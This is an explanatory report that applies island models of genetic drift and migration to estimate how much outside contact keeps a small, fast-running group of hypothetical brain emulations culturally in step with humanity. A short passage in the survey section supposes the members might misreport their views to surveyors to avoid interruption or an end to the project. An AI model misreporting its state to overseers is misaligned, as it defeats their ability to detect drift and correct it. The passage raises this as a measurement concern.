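# How much outside contact keeps a small, fast-running group culturally in step with everyone else

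## The question and the island model

People learn most of their language, manners and moral opinions from other people. Researchers who study cultural evolution call this copying cultural transmission, and they call the alternative forms of a trait, such as two rival answers to a moral question, variants. A small group whose members copy mostly from one another drifts away from the wider population over time, even when nobody wants it to and the new ways are no better than the old. Contact with outsiders counteracts this drift. Island models, which population geneticists devised to find out how much migration keeps separate populations genetically alike, quantify these two opposing effects.

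This report applies the models to an extreme case, in which twenty human minds run a hundred times faster than everyone else's. In one calendar year they live through a century, and they spend most of it with one another, because when an outsider takes a minute to answer a question, the team member who asked it experiences a wait of an hour and forty minutes. In a century, a country's views on divorce, hanging and who may vote can change. Anyone relying on the team's judgement at the end of the year would want to know how far its members' views had drifted from those of ordinary people, and how much contact during the year would have prevented it.

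### Minds that could run fast

The minds in the example could be brain emulations, computer models that reproduce how a particular person's brain works. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style and opinions but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. A faithful emulation would start with the person's own memories and upbringing and would learn from others as people do, so models of human culture apply to it.

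Nobody has built one. Complete maps of a brain's wiring exist only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest volume of human brain mapped down to the synapse (the junction between two neurons) is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Human checkers had fully corrected 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in it. Images of a whole human brain at that level of detail would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

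Larger models exist, but they don't represent any particular person. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale of a human brain, on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. The researchers estimated the number of neurons in each region from magnetic resonance scans and drew the strengths of the synapses from a bell curve. They kept those strengths fixed during a run because they judged that there was too little biological evidence on how learning alters synapses across a whole brain. Since the network cannot learn, it cannot adopt anyone's opinion, and a group of twenty copies could not develop a culture that drifts.

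Work on the fruit fly has come closer. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) took the wiring of one fly's brain and nerve cord, 172,433 neurons, gave the neurons settings from an earlier model without tuning them, and connected the network to a simulated body. The virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas. When each neuron kept its number of connections but the partners were shuffled, the fly reached 18%, so the wiring plainly accounts for much of the behaviour, though not all of it. Of fifteen neural pathways with a known role in the living animal, seven passed every test, and some of the failures came from things that a wiring map omits, such as electrical junctions between neurons and the background activity of a live brain. In the region where flies store memories of smells, 68% of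 the cells fired in response to an odour, against 5 to 10% in a real fly, until Minnick and colleagues reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its strength. When enthusiasts began connecting fly brains to video games that autumn, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault pointed out that "we have not uploaded flies", and his *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) describes what the demonstrations leave out.

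Forecasts of when a human brain emulation might arrive differ widely. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay whose author had spent a year on a long report about the subject, considers it plausible that present readers will live to see one, probably within a few decades. Respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey of expert forecasts, did not expect one soon and thought it unclear whether anyone would ever manage it. Running an emulation a hundred times faster than life would be harder still, since according to Zanichelli and colleagues even real-time simulation of a mammal's brain strains the memory and internal connections of present machines.

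The figures of twenty minds and a hundredfold speed-up are therefore round numbers for a hypothetical case. The models apply to any small group that learns mainly from itself, with or without special hardware. Such groups have always existed, for instance in remote villages.

### Drift in a group of twenty

Suppose ten of the twenty members think it is wrong to read a dead friend's letters (variant A) and the other ten think it is not (variant B). Each member then picks one of the twenty at random, possibly himself, and adopts that person's answer. Nobody argues, and neither answer has any advantage.

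The most likely result is another even split, but its probability is only about 18%. The count of A will usually miss ten by one, two or three. If it comes out at twelve, the next round starts from twelve, and nothing draws the count back towards ten, since the members copy the group as it is now and have no record of how it used to be. Over several rounds the count might go 10, 12, 11, 14, 13, 16, 15, 18, 19, 20. Once all twenty members hold A, there is no one left to copy B from, so A stays unless someone reinvents B or hears it from outside. By the standard approximation in population genetics, a group of twenty that begins evenly split takes a little under thirty rounds, on average, to reach unanimity on either A or B.

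This is drift, a change in how common a variant is that comes only from chance in who copies whom. The chance that a variant takes over equals its share at the start. If a hundred such teams started evenly split and had no contact with one another, about fifty would end up unanimous for A and about fifty for B. The average across the teams would still be about even, but two teams picked at random would have an even chance of disagreeing completely.

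Chance changes a small group faster than a large one. In a team of twenty, one round of copying typically shifts the share holding A by about eleven percentage points. In a town of 2,000, the typical shift is about one point, and unanimity takes nearly 2,800 rounds. In a population of billions, the effect of chance is too small to notice. So when chance makes a small team diverge from the wider world, nearly all of the change happens in the team.

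Random copying is a useful baseline, although people don't settle moral questions this way. It leaves out every reason for preferring one answer to another, so it shows how much divergence would appear even if the members had no such reasons.

### Wright's islands

The American geneticist Sewall Wright published the corresponding model for genes in 1931. He imagined a species living on many islands, each with N breeding individuals. Within each island, genes drift by chance, as opinions do in the team, because some parents happen to leave more offspring than others. Some individuals also move between islands in every generation. The share of newcomers on an island is called m. *Assessment of the Global Variance Effective Size of Subdivided Populations* defines m more exactly as the fraction of an island's offspring whose parents come from a common pool, to which all the islands contribute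 equally, including the island itself.

Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, restated this model for cultural traits. In each time step every person leaves home with probability m, and the leavers then scatter at random over the places they have vacated. If p is the share of a group that holds variant A, and P is the share in the pool of migrants, the share after migration is

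p′ = (1 − m)p + mP

The first term comes from the people who stayed and the second from the people who arrived. Subtracting P from both sides gives the gap between the group and the pool after migration: p′ − P = (1 − m)(p − P). Each step removes a fraction m of the remaining gap. The gap halves in about seven steps when m is 10% and about seventy when m is 1%.

*Model 7*, a chapter of a programming tutorial on cultural evolution, simulates migration between two groups of 10,000 people each. When everyone in one group starts with A and everyone in the other with B, both groups end at an even split, quickly if the migration rate m is 10% and slowly if it is 1%. If the groups start with 10% and 50% holding A, both end at the average, 30%. Migration alone, however little, eventually removes the differences between groups. In small groups, drift keeps creating new differences while migration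 removes old ones, and the gap settles at a level that depends on the strength of each.

Wright's archipelago does not quite fit the team. Its islands are equals that converge on an average to which all have contributed, whereas twenty minds among eight billion people are like one very small island beside a continent. Geneticists use the mainland-island model for that situation. *Invasion and migration of spatially self‐limiting gene drives*, a study of engineered genes that spread themselves through wild populations, describes a mainland so large and far away that migrants come from it and none return. *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations* uses the arrangement closest to the one needed here, in which N islanders carry a single copy of each gene and mainlanders replace about Nm of them in every generation. The equation above still holds, with P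 now standing for the share of the mainland that holds variant A. The islanders do not affect P, and migration pulls the island's share towards it.

The one-way assumption may not hold for a fast team. Twenty people who do a century of thinking in a single year might write a great deal, and the mainland might read it and be persuaded. The gap would then close because the mainland had moved toward the team, while the team would be no closer to the mainland's original culture. Keeping P fixed excludes this possibility. That suits the question of how much the team must hear from outside, but it would be wrong for asking how much the team might change the rest of the world.

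### From genes to opinions

Each genetic term needs a cultural counterpart before the model can say anything about opinions.

| Genetics | Culture | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Island population | Team | N members |
| Gene copy | One member's present answer to one question | |
| Generation | Renewal period: the time in which a member, on average, adopts a given trait afresh | |
| Migrant | An adoption copied from the mainland | m as a share of all adoptions in a renewal period, Nm as a number |
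| Mutation | An invention: an adoption that copies nobody | u as a share of all adoptions in a renewal period |

Most of these swaps are harmless, though each brings a complication. Humans carry two copies of most genes but hold, in the model, one answer to each question, so a factor of four in the geneticists' formulas becomes a factor of two for culture. The generation is harder to carry over. In genetics, its length is the time between parents and children, but people may renew their slang every few years and their views on the afterlife once in a lifetime, so a single team has a different generation length for each trait. Mesoudi's model allows a similar choice, since a time step can stand for a biological generation in studies of long-term history or for the years between two censuses in studies of present-day society. People also invent often and usually with a purpose, whereas genes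 mutate rarely and without one, so u may be many times larger for culture than for genes.

The largest change is in what counts as migration. In Wright's model, and in Mesoudi's, people move and bring their traits with them. But the equation represents migration only as the share of variants now on the island that came from the mainland in the last step. A team member who adopts the conclusion of an outsider's essay adds one such variant, just as a newcomer would. Contact can therefore have the same effect as migration without anyone moving.

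Only adoptions count toward m, so a member who reads a hundred outside essays and keeps every opinion unchanged adds nothing to it. One value of m also cannot describe a whole culture. A migrant arrives with a complete set of genes, but a reader can adopt an outsider's view of diet and ignore the same outsider's view of God, which leaves the team close to the mainland on one trait and far from it on another.

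Bringing people into a group is a less reliable form of contact than it looks, because migrants can change their minds even though they can't change their genes. Mesoudi cites a study of four generations of immigrant families in the United States in which 13 of 26 attitudes, on subjects such as family, religion and government, moved at least halfway to the values of the adopted country between the first generation and the second. Someone who joined a team of twenty and soon adopted its opinions would count as a migrant in the genetic model but would do little to keep the team in step with everyone else.

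The best-known result of the island model can now be applied to culture. Wright found that a few migrants per generation are enough to hold back drift, whatever the size of the population. The geneticist Razib Khan explains why (*Why only one migrant per generation keeps divergence at bay*). Smaller populations drift faster, but each migrant makes up a larger share of them, and the two effects cancel. One outside adoption per renewal period is 5% of adoptions in a team of twenty and 0.05% in a town of 2,000, but it protects both against drift about equally.

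The meaning of "a few" is less settled. Khan notes that some conservation geneticists would set the number closer to ten than to one. The difference is trivial for a large population, but in a team of twenty, ten outside adoptions would mean that half of everything the members adopted came from people outside the team. That is demanding for minds that live a hundred times faster than those people.

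The result may also apply to culture, since it depends on copying and chance and on very little that is specific to genes. *The evolutionary ecology of molecular replicators* takes it as a starting point for things that copy themselves in general. But people have always migrated, usually in far greater numbers than one per generation, and yet by the estimate that Mesoudi cites, cultural differences between human groups are more than ten times as large as genetic ones. Something in the way people learn from each other must be keeping groups different where the genetic model predicts they would become alike. Whether a few outside adoptions would keep a team in step depends on what that is, and the following sections consider the possible causes in turn.

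## Deciding what should stay in step and measuring the gap

The model can't determine which of the team's traits should stay close to the mainland's or how large a gap is acceptable. People have to decide both before they can work out how much contact the team needs.

### Choosing the traits

Twenty people who spent a century mostly with one another would change in many ways, and outsiders would have no reason to mind most of them. The members would coin words for things they dealt with every day and settle into their own mealtimes and jokes. Some changes would be intended. A team that runs fast to solve a hard problem should end up with better working methods than it started with, and enough contact to hold those methods at everyone else's level would defeat the purpose of running fast.

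Divergence does harm when it changes judgements that other people rely on the team to make. Moral norms are the obvious case, such as those about when a lie is acceptable. Trust matters because it determines whose evidence the members believe, and a team that came to distrust strangers would stop learning from them. If the members gradually stopped giving weight to the interests of foreigners, or of people not yet born, their advice could look as careful as ever and still fail to consider them.

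It is not always clear which changes are harmful and which are harmless. Jargon is usually harmless, but suppose the team comes to use "harm" only for physical injury. Its members would still agree with everyone else that harming people is wrong, but they would mean something narrower by it. The words people use to discuss the protected traits therefore need protecting too.

Each trait on the list needs its own amount of contact to stay in step. Migrants have heavy contact with their new country in most parts of life, yet some of their traits can change much more than others. In the studies that Mesoudi collects, second-generation British Bangladeshis had moved a long way towards local habits of explaining other people's behaviour but differed little from their parents in religiosity. Among Tongan Americans born in the United States, the estimated rate of change was about zero for customs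 of sibling adoption and 0.87 for the ranking of family lines. In another of the studies, attitudes to trust shifted more than family and moral values did. A schedule of contact that kept the team's attitudes to trust in step could therefore let its moral values fall behind.

### The definition of F

Wright's measure of divergence, F, is the variance of a variant's frequency across groups, divided by p(1 − p):

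F = Var(pᵢ) / [p(1 − p)]

Here pᵢ is the share of group i that holds the variant, and p is the share on the mainland. The variance is the average squared difference between pᵢ and p. The divisor p(1 − p) is the largest value the variance can reach, which happens when everyone within each group holds the same variant. F is 0 when all the groups match the mainland and 1 when each group is uniform but the groups differ. For a single team, one can imagine many teams under the same conditions and ask how far a typical one would be from the mainland.

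If the mainland is evenly split on a question, p(1 − p) = 0.25. When F is 0.1, the variance is 0.025, and its square root, the typical distance, is about 0.16. The team's share therefore typically lies about 16 points from the mainland's, so about seven or thirteen of the twenty members hold variant A, instead of the ten that would match exactly. Roughly a third of such teams would be further away.

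| F | Typical gap when the mainland is split 50–50 | Typical gap when it is split 90–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 7 points |
| 0.1 | 16 points | 9 points |
| 0.3 | 27 points | 16 points |
| 1 | 50 points | 30 points |

The gap grows with the square root of F, so F has to quadruple for the gap to double. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) therefore warn in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* against reading an F of 0.6 as twice the distance of an F of 0.3.

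For norms that nearly everyone holds, the typical gap can mislead, because the concern is the rare team that departs from them. If 99% of the mainland condemns some act, an F of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of about three points, or less than one member of the team. Most such teams would condemn the act unanimously, but occasionally one would contain several dissenters.

F improves on a comparison of averages because it accounts for how much opinions vary within each group. Muthukrishna and colleagues point to Brazil and Turkey, which have almost the same score on a widely used index of individualism (38 and 37), although beliefs and values vary more from person to person in Brazil.

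### How far apart real societies are

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, wanted to know whether competition between large groups could have shaped human cooperation, which depends on how much such groups differ. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and habits, and treated each question as a gene and its answers as the gene's variants. They then calculated F, a measure of how much groups differ, between neighbouring countries and found a mean of about 0.08. The genetic figure is more than ten times smaller, so it must be below 0.008.

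Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so comparisons across the world give a wider range. Muthukrishna and colleagues used answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. The cultural distance from the United States is 0.026 for Canada, 0.046 for Great Britain, 0.115 for Japan, 0.150 for China and 0.234 for Egypt. Differences inside a country can be as large as those between countries. The average distance between regions is 0.11 in India, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Single traits vary much more than these averages. Mesoudi cites values from 0.008 to 0.612 for various attitudes, and 0.09 for a folktale. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, the cultural differences between ethnolinguistic groups fall within the range of earlier findings.

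From here on, the working target is an F of 0.1. This is a choice, because the theory doesn't identify 0.1 as the point at which a team stops being representative. Mesoudi calls it "perhaps a reasonable benchmark" for the differences between human groups, but that doesn't establish how much a team can safely differ from the people who depend on it. Someone might insist on 0.02 for a team that advises on who should receive scarce medical treatment, which corresponds to a typical gap of seven percentage points on an evenly split question. If a team only checks proofs, 0.3 might be acceptable.

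The target is stricter than the survey figures make it look, because it measures the team's distance from the mainland, whereas the score for two countries depends on how far each is from the midpoint between them. Muthukrishna and colleagues also give two formulas that differ by a factor of two when there are only two groups. On an evenly split question, two countries that score 0.08 are 20 or 28 points apart, depending on the formula, while a team at the target is 16 points from the mainland. Scoring the team and the mainland as two countries would give 0.025 or 0.05, about the distance of Canada or Great Britain from the United States.

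### Groups that share nothing

Wright devised F for traits with two variants. It can fail badly when a trait has many. The general formula uses the chance that two people disagree:

F = (H_T − H_S) / H_T

H_S is the chance that two people picked at random from the same group hold different variants, and H_T is the same chance for two people picked from all the groups pooled.

Suppose the members are asked which saying best sums up a good life. The team names ten sayings, each chosen by two people. A comparison group from the mainland names ten others, also equally popular. Two people from the same group disagree with probability 0.9. The pool has twenty equally common sayings, so two people drawn from it disagree with probability 0.95. F is the difference, 0.05, divided by 0.95, or about 0.05. The team comfortably meets the target even though it shares no sayings with the comparison group.

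In 2008 Lou Jost proposed a different measure, D:

D = [(H_T − H_S) / (1 − H_S)] × [d / (d − 1)]

where d is the number of groups. For the sayings, D is (0.05 / 0.1) × 2 = 1, its maximum, which it reaches only when the groups share no variants at all. The two measures can also part company in the other direction. Jost, Archer and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiation measures for conservation genetics*, describe ten groups that are each unanimous, nine of them for the same variant. F is 1, because every group is uniform. D is 0.2, because only nine of the 45 possible pairs of groups disagree.

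F fails for traits with many variants because it cannot exceed 1 − H_S, however different the groups are, as Meirmans and Hedrick explain in *Assessing population structure*. If each group holds ten equally common variants, the ceiling is 0.1, so the trait always meets the working target. Meirmans and Hedrick cite two races of the common shrew that shared no variants of one genetic marker but had an F of only 0.19.

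F measures how close the groups are to internal unanimity, which geneticists call fixation. Jost argued that people had been using it to answer a different question, and Jost and colleagues quote Wright himself saying that it measures "the degree of completion of the process of fixation, not absolute differentiation."

Defenders of F reply that D depends heavily on how often new variants of a trait arise, so two traits in the same pair of groups can have very different D values even though the contact between the groups was the same. F depends mainly on group size and contact as long as invention is rare by comparison, which makes it more useful for setting a contact rate. According to the Zoological Society of London's summary of a 2015 study by J. Wang, the usual estimate of F is accurate when population size and migration matter more than mutation and too low when they matter less. This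 is a problem for measuring culture, where invention is common.

The dispute has more or less ended in agreement that the measures have different uses. Meirmans and Hedrick recommend reporting F with a second measure, usually F divided by its highest possible value. That ratio is exactly 1 for the sayings. Jost and colleagues now describe F and D as complementary, and note that they give similar results when there are two groups and two variants. F is adequate for the team's yes-or-no moral questions. For open-ended questions, surveyors should also calculate D, or sort the answers into a few classes before calculating F.

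### Surveying the team

Surveyors would ask the team and a large sample of the mainland the same questions, then repeat the survey, since they could not tell from a single survey whether the team had drifted or was unusual to begin with. At a hundredfold speed-up, the members would age more than eight years between monthly surveys, so surveyors would have to question the team every few days.

Suitable questions already exist. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* uses one set about how far people trust their neighbours, people they have just met, and people of another religion or nationality, and another about whether it can be justifiable to cheat on taxes, take a bribe or claim benefits to which one is not entitled. Both sets passed a test of whether the questions relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in different countries, so they are a reasonable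 starting point for a team that might come to read questions differently from everyone else.

People also differ in how they use an answer scale. Muthukrishna and colleagues dealt with this by merging "very important" with "rather important", and the two negative answers with each other, so that only opposite opinions counted as different. But merging hides changes in how strongly people hold an opinion. A team that went from thinking bribery very wrong to thinking it slightly wrong would appear not to have changed, so its surveyors should also keep the original answers.

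The mainland needs defining too. Humanity is a mixture of populations that differ from one another, so a team drawn entirely from one country would start at some distance from the average. Distance also leaves out direction, so two teams could both meet the target after drifting in opposite directions. Sweden and Colombia, for example, are about equally far from the United States, at 0.115 and 0.102, but 0.261 from each other.

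With only twenty members, chance accounts for much of any measured gap. If the organisers picked the members at random from an evenly split mainland, the team's share would typically differ from the mainland's by 11 percentage points on the first day, which corresponds to an F of 1/20, or 0.05. That is half of the target before any copying takes place. Muthukrishna and colleagues left out regions with fewer than 100 respondents, and the same calculation gives 0.01 for a sample of 100.

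*The effect of innovation and sex-specific migration on neutral cultural differentiation*, by Yeaman, Bshary and Lehmann, uses a definition that removes this starting error. It compares the chance that two different members of a group both hold a variant with the chance for two people from the whole population, so a randomly chosen team scores zero on average. This definition is better for judging whether the contact is effective. The working target keeps the variance definition, which includes the starting error, because the actual gap affects anyone who relies on the team, whatever caused it.

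A single question gives a very rough estimate of F, because a team can end up close to the mainland or far from it by chance. Averaging over more questions gives a better estimate. If the true F is 0.1, the average over ten unrelated questions would typically fall between about 0.06 and 0.14, and the average over fifty would fall between 0.08 and 0.12. Real opinions are correlated, so fifty real questions would give a less precise estimate than this. An average can also hide a large gap on one important question. If the team became unanimous on a question that divides the mainland evenly, F for that question would be 1, but the average over fifty would rise by only 0.02. Surveyors should therefore check the largest individual gaps as well as the average.

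The members might also give the answers they think the surveyors want. They would know what the survey was for, and if a bad result meant interruptions or an end to the project, they would have a motive to report the opinions they remember from outside. A team could drift a long way while its members still knew what ordinary people think.

Records of behaviour are harder to fake than survey answers. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared their survey distances with other measures, including the number of parking tickets that United Nations diplomats in New York left unpaid while immunity protected them. The average ranged from zero to 249 per diplomat, depending on the country they represented. For the team, the equivalent would be decisions that members made for reasons other than the measurement, such as how they shared credit for a discovery or whether they reported an error in their own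 favour.

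## Contact needed when the only cause of divergence is chance

When members copy one another at random and no opinion has an advantage, a team's drift depends on how often two members copy the same person and how often members copy someone outside the team. Tracing each opinion back through the people it was copied from shows how these two rates combine.

### Two chains of copying

Suppose two members of the team, Ana and Ben, have each answered the question about a dead friend's letters. Ana copied her answer from Carl in the last renewal period, Carl copied his from Dana in the period before, and so on. Ben's answer has a similar chain. If the two chains, traced back, meet at one person before either leaves the team, Ana and Ben must agree, because they hold copies of the same answer. If one chain leaves the team first, because somebody in it copied an outsider, the two answers have separate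 origins, and Ana and Ben agree only as often as any two people on the mainland do.

F is the chance that the chains meet before either of them leaves. In any one period, the chance that two members copied the same person is c, which under random copying is 1/N, or 5% in a team of twenty. The chance that at least one of them copied an outsider is just under 2m, since either might have done so. When both chances are small, F is the first as a share of the total:

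F ≈ (1/N) / (1/N + 2m) = 1 / (1 + 2Nm)

Yeaman and colleagues worked out the exact version, along with terms for invention and for differences between the sexes that this case doesn't need. If F is the present value and F′ the value one renewal period later, then

F′ = (1 − m)² [c + (1 − c)F]

The factor (1 − m)² is the chance that neither member copied an outsider. If neither did, they copied the same person with probability c, and then they certainly share a source. Otherwise they copied two different members, who themselves share a source with probability F. Contact and drift balance when F stops changing, so F can replace F′. Collecting the terms in F gives

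F [1 − (1 − m)²(1 − c)] = (1 − m)² c

and therefore

F = (1 − m)² c / [1 − (1 − m)²(1 − c)]

Goudet and Weir (2023), in *An allele-sharing, moment-based estimator of global, population-specific and population-pair FST*, give the same equation for islands that take in migrants from a continent of unlimited size, with a small extra term for mutation and with 1/(2N) in place of c. The 2 appears because people carry two copies of most genes, and it changes the approximation to 1/(1 + 4Nm). Some genes, like opinions, come in a single version per person. One example is mitochondrial DNA, which passes down the female line. For such genes, Whitlock and McCauley (1999), in *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*, give the formula with 2Nm instead of 4Nm, where N and m refer only to the sex that transmits them.

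One migrant per generation therefore holds F at 0.2 for ordinary genes, the figure Carr (2025) uses to teach the relationship in *4250 Fst vs Nm*. One outside adoption per renewal period holds it only at about 0.33 for culture. On a question that divides the mainland evenly, an F of a third means every possible split of the team is about equally likely, so a team of twenty is as likely to be unanimous for variant A as to be split ten against ten. The chance that at least seventeen of them agree is about 38%, compared with about one in 400 for twenty people picked at random from the mainland.

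### What a team of twenty needs

In a team of twenty, one outside adoption per renewal period is a contact share of 5%, and the exact formula gives an F of about 0.32. Two outside adoptions bring F down to 0.18. To reach 0.1, members must copy outsiders for about 17% of everything they adopt, or 3.4 adoptions per renewal period. Ten, the number that some conservation geneticists prefer, would bring F below 0.02. These figures and all those below for a team of twenty are calculated from the published formulas, and nobody has measured them in a real team.

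A large group needs about 4.5 outside adoptions to reach the same F, since 1/(1 + 2 × 4.5) = 0.1. Making the group even larger hardly changes this number, because a group a hundred times larger drifts a hundred times more slowly and so needs a contact share only a hundredth as large.

By contrast, the same share of contact affects groups of different sizes very differently. Goudet and Weir simulated six islands with populations from 10 to 5,000, each taking in one migrant per thousand residents each generation, and the smaller islands diverged further from the continent. By their approximate formula, F settles at about 0.96 on the smallest island and 0.05 on the largest.

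Whitlock and McCauley consider the shortcut of using Nm alone to be safe when the migration rate is below about 10%. A team of twenty needs a higher rate, which is why the exact formula gives 3.4 adoptions instead of the shortcut's 4.5. When members copy outsiders this often, many pairs have separate sources because one member has just copied an outsider.

There is a complication in the target itself. F as calculated here leaves out the luck involved in choosing the members, which the working target of 0.1 includes. The two measures are related by a simple formula:

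whole gap = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) × F

In a team of twenty, an F of 0.1 between members corresponds to a whole gap of 0.145. On an evenly split question, the team's share then typically lies 19 percentage points from the mainland's, compared with 16 for a whole gap of 0.1. Reducing the whole gap to 0.1 takes a contact share of 27%.

| Team size | Contact share for F of 0.1 between members | Outside adoptions | Contact share for a whole gap of 0.1 | Outside adoptions |
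|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 2.7 | 100% | 10 |
| 20 | 17% | 3.4 | 27% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 4.2% | 4.2 | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.22% | 4.5 | 0.23% | 4.5 |

Ten people picked at random already have a gap of 0.1, so a team of ten can meet the stricter version only if its members never copy one another. The difference between the two versions disappears for large groups. The calculations below use F between members because that is the part of the gap that contact can reduce. The formula above converts F to the whole gap.

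### Leaders

Random copying gives all twenty members equal influence, which is rare in real groups. Yeaman and colleagues let c take any value so that their formula could also describe a group in which many members learn from one dominant individual.

Suppose that half of what members copy from one another comes from a single leader, and the rest comes equally from the other nineteen. The probability that two members both copied the leader is 1/4, and the probability that they both copied the same ordinary member is 1/4 × 1/19, or about 0.013. Adding these gives a c of about 0.26, about five times the figure for random copying. The team then drifts as fast as a group of about four people who copy one another at random. Geneticists call 1/c the effective size.

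A contact share of 17% would leave such a team with an F of 0.37. Lowering F to 0.1 would take a share of about 45%, so members would have to copy outsiders almost as often as they copied one another.

Effective size is often far below the head count in nature too. Whitlock and McCauley report that, by the best estimates, it averages about 10% of the actual population, though the figure varies enormously between species. They conclude that the real number of migrants may be ten or more times the number estimated from F. At 10%, a team of twenty would drift like a team of two, and its members would need to take about 57% of their answers from outside.

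The effect of contact also depends on which members have it. Yeaman and colleagues mainly considered animals whose males move between groups while the females stay. If the young copy only females, new males do not reduce the differences between the females of different groups, however many arrive. Vervet monkeys may be an example. Males do most of the moving, females do most of the caring for the young, and in field experiments the monkeys paid more attention to females than to males. Neighbouring groups differ markedly in behaviour although their genes are nearly the same. Yeaman and colleagues note that selection could also have contributed to this pattern.

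The equivalent in a team would be for junior members to read everything that arrives from outside while everyone copies the senior members. The team would appear to have plenty of outside contact but would drift almost as if it had none.

Giving the contact to the leader works better than spreading it evenly over the team. If the leader takes every answer from outsiders and nobody else has any contact, the team's overall contact share is 5%, and F between two of the other members settles at about 0.34. The same amount of contact spread evenly would give 0.71. Even then, the leader can't bring the team to 0.1, because a leader holds only one answer at a time. If the mainland is evenly split, the leader is on one side, and half of the copying inside the team goes to that side.

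### How quickly the gap opens

The formula for F gives the level at which the team eventually settles. The recursion also shows how fast it gets there, because each renewal period multiplies the remaining distance to the final level by (1 − m)²(1 − c). The time to cover half the distance is therefore

ln(1/2) / ln[(1 − m)²(1 − c)]

which is Whitlock and McCauley's formula for genes with c in place of 1/(2N). An isolated team of twenty takes about 13.5 renewal periods to go halfway to complete divergence. With a contact share of 5% the half-time is 4.5 periods, and with 17% it is 1.6. More contact lowers the final level and also brings the team to it sooner.

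A town of 2,000 and a team of twenty that each adopt one outside answer per renewal period end up with about the same F, but the town takes about 460 periods to get halfway to that level. If each period lasted ten years, that would be about 4,600 years. Most real towns can't have reached their final level, because their size and contact don't stay the same for that long. A small team can reach its final level well within a century of its own time.

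How far a trait drifts in a century depends on how often members renew it. For an isolated team that starts as a random sample, F rises to 0.92 in a hundred years if members renew the trait every two years, as they might with slang. It rises to 0.40 if they renew it every ten years, and to just under 0.1 if they renew it every fifty years, as some people do with religious convictions. Even with no contact, chance alone would therefore barely move the most settled convictions past the target in a century. Drift becomes a danger to those convictions if the team runs for longer than a century, or if members reconsider them more often than people normally do.

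Interruptions in contact matter for traits that members renew quickly. If a team held F at 0.1 and then lost contact for three renewal periods, F would rise to 0.23. After contact resumed at 17%, half of that increase would disappear in 1.6 periods.

### Outsiders who never change their minds

So far, each adoption from outside has drawn on the whole mainland. An alternative is to place a few outsiders in the team permanently, where they run at its speed but keep their original views. Physicists who study opinion have analysed this arrangement using the voter model, in which, at each step, a randomly chosen person adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. The permanent outsiders correspond to the model's "zealots", whom others can copy but who never change their own opinion.

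The plain voter model predicts a consensus that democracies never reach. To explain why, Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, added equal numbers of zealots on both sides. Opinion then varied around an even split, by an amount that depended on the number of zealots but not on the number of voters. With eight zealots on each side, the share holding one opinion is typically about 12 percentage points from one half, whether there are a thousand ordinary voters or a million. The pattern was similar when voters copied only their neighbours on a ring or a square grid, which is somewhat reassuring for real teams, whose members don't all talk to one another equally.

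The two chains explain why size drops out. In the voter model people change their minds one at a time. Follow Ana's and Ben's answers back, and at each step one chain jumps to a randomly chosen person. If it lands on another ordinary member, the search goes on. It ends only when the chain lands on the one person who holds the other chain, or on one of the Z permanent outsiders. The chance that the chains meet first is therefore one in Z + 1:

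F = 1 / (1 + Z)

where Z counts the outsiders on both sides together. One on each side gives an F of 1/3, and Mobilia and colleagues found that every split is then equally likely. This is the result that one outside adoption per renewal period gives in the earlier model. Nine outsiders reach the target of 0.1.

The figures of nine outsiders and 3.4 outside adoptions count different things. Nine of the 28 people each member might copy are outsiders, so members take 32% of their answers from outsiders, or 6.4 adoptions per renewal period. This is still higher than 3.4 because the earlier formula assumes that everyone renews at the same moment, so two chains can meet in a given period only if both members copied the same person. When people renew at different times, Ana can copy an answer that Ben still holds, and later Ben can copy Ana's, so members have about twice as many opportunities to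 become alike by chance. People generally change their minds at different times, so the contact share of 17% is better read as a minimum, and 32% is probably closer to what a real team would need.

The choice of outsiders matters as much as their number, because the team's average opinion follows theirs. When Mobilia and colleagues simulated a thousand voters with 120 zealots on one side and 60 on the other, opinion settled around two thirds to one third. Nine people can't match the mainland on every question, so if the organisers drew nine at random and kept them for good, the nine would bring their own sampling error, and F measured from the mainland would be 2/(1 + Z), or 0.2. Getting back to 0.1 would take nineteen permanent outsiders, almost as many as there are members. Regularly replacing the outsiders would require fewer at a time, because the errors of successive groups would tend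 to cancel.

Replacement would also help because real people who lived among the team for years would probably change their opinions, as many immigrants do, whereas the model's zealots never change theirs.

Too few permanent outsiders can leave a team worse off than a formula for the average gap suggests. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), which reviews later work on such outsiders, called zealots, reports that when there are few of them, groups tend to be mostly for one variant or mostly for the other. Above a critical number, most groups are near the middle. In the simple voter model with an evenly divided mainland, that number is one outsider for each variant. A team below that level is nearly unanimous for long periods and may then swing to the other side, rather than keeping a mild, steady lean.

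### The one-migrant rule and its critics

Conservationists face a similar problem when roads and farms cut an animal population into pieces. Their rule of thumb is that one migrant per generation into each piece is enough. *The One-Migrant-per-Generation Rule in Conservation and Management* (Mills and Allendorf, 1996) concluded that one migrant is a desirable minimum but too few for many natural populations, and recommended one to ten.

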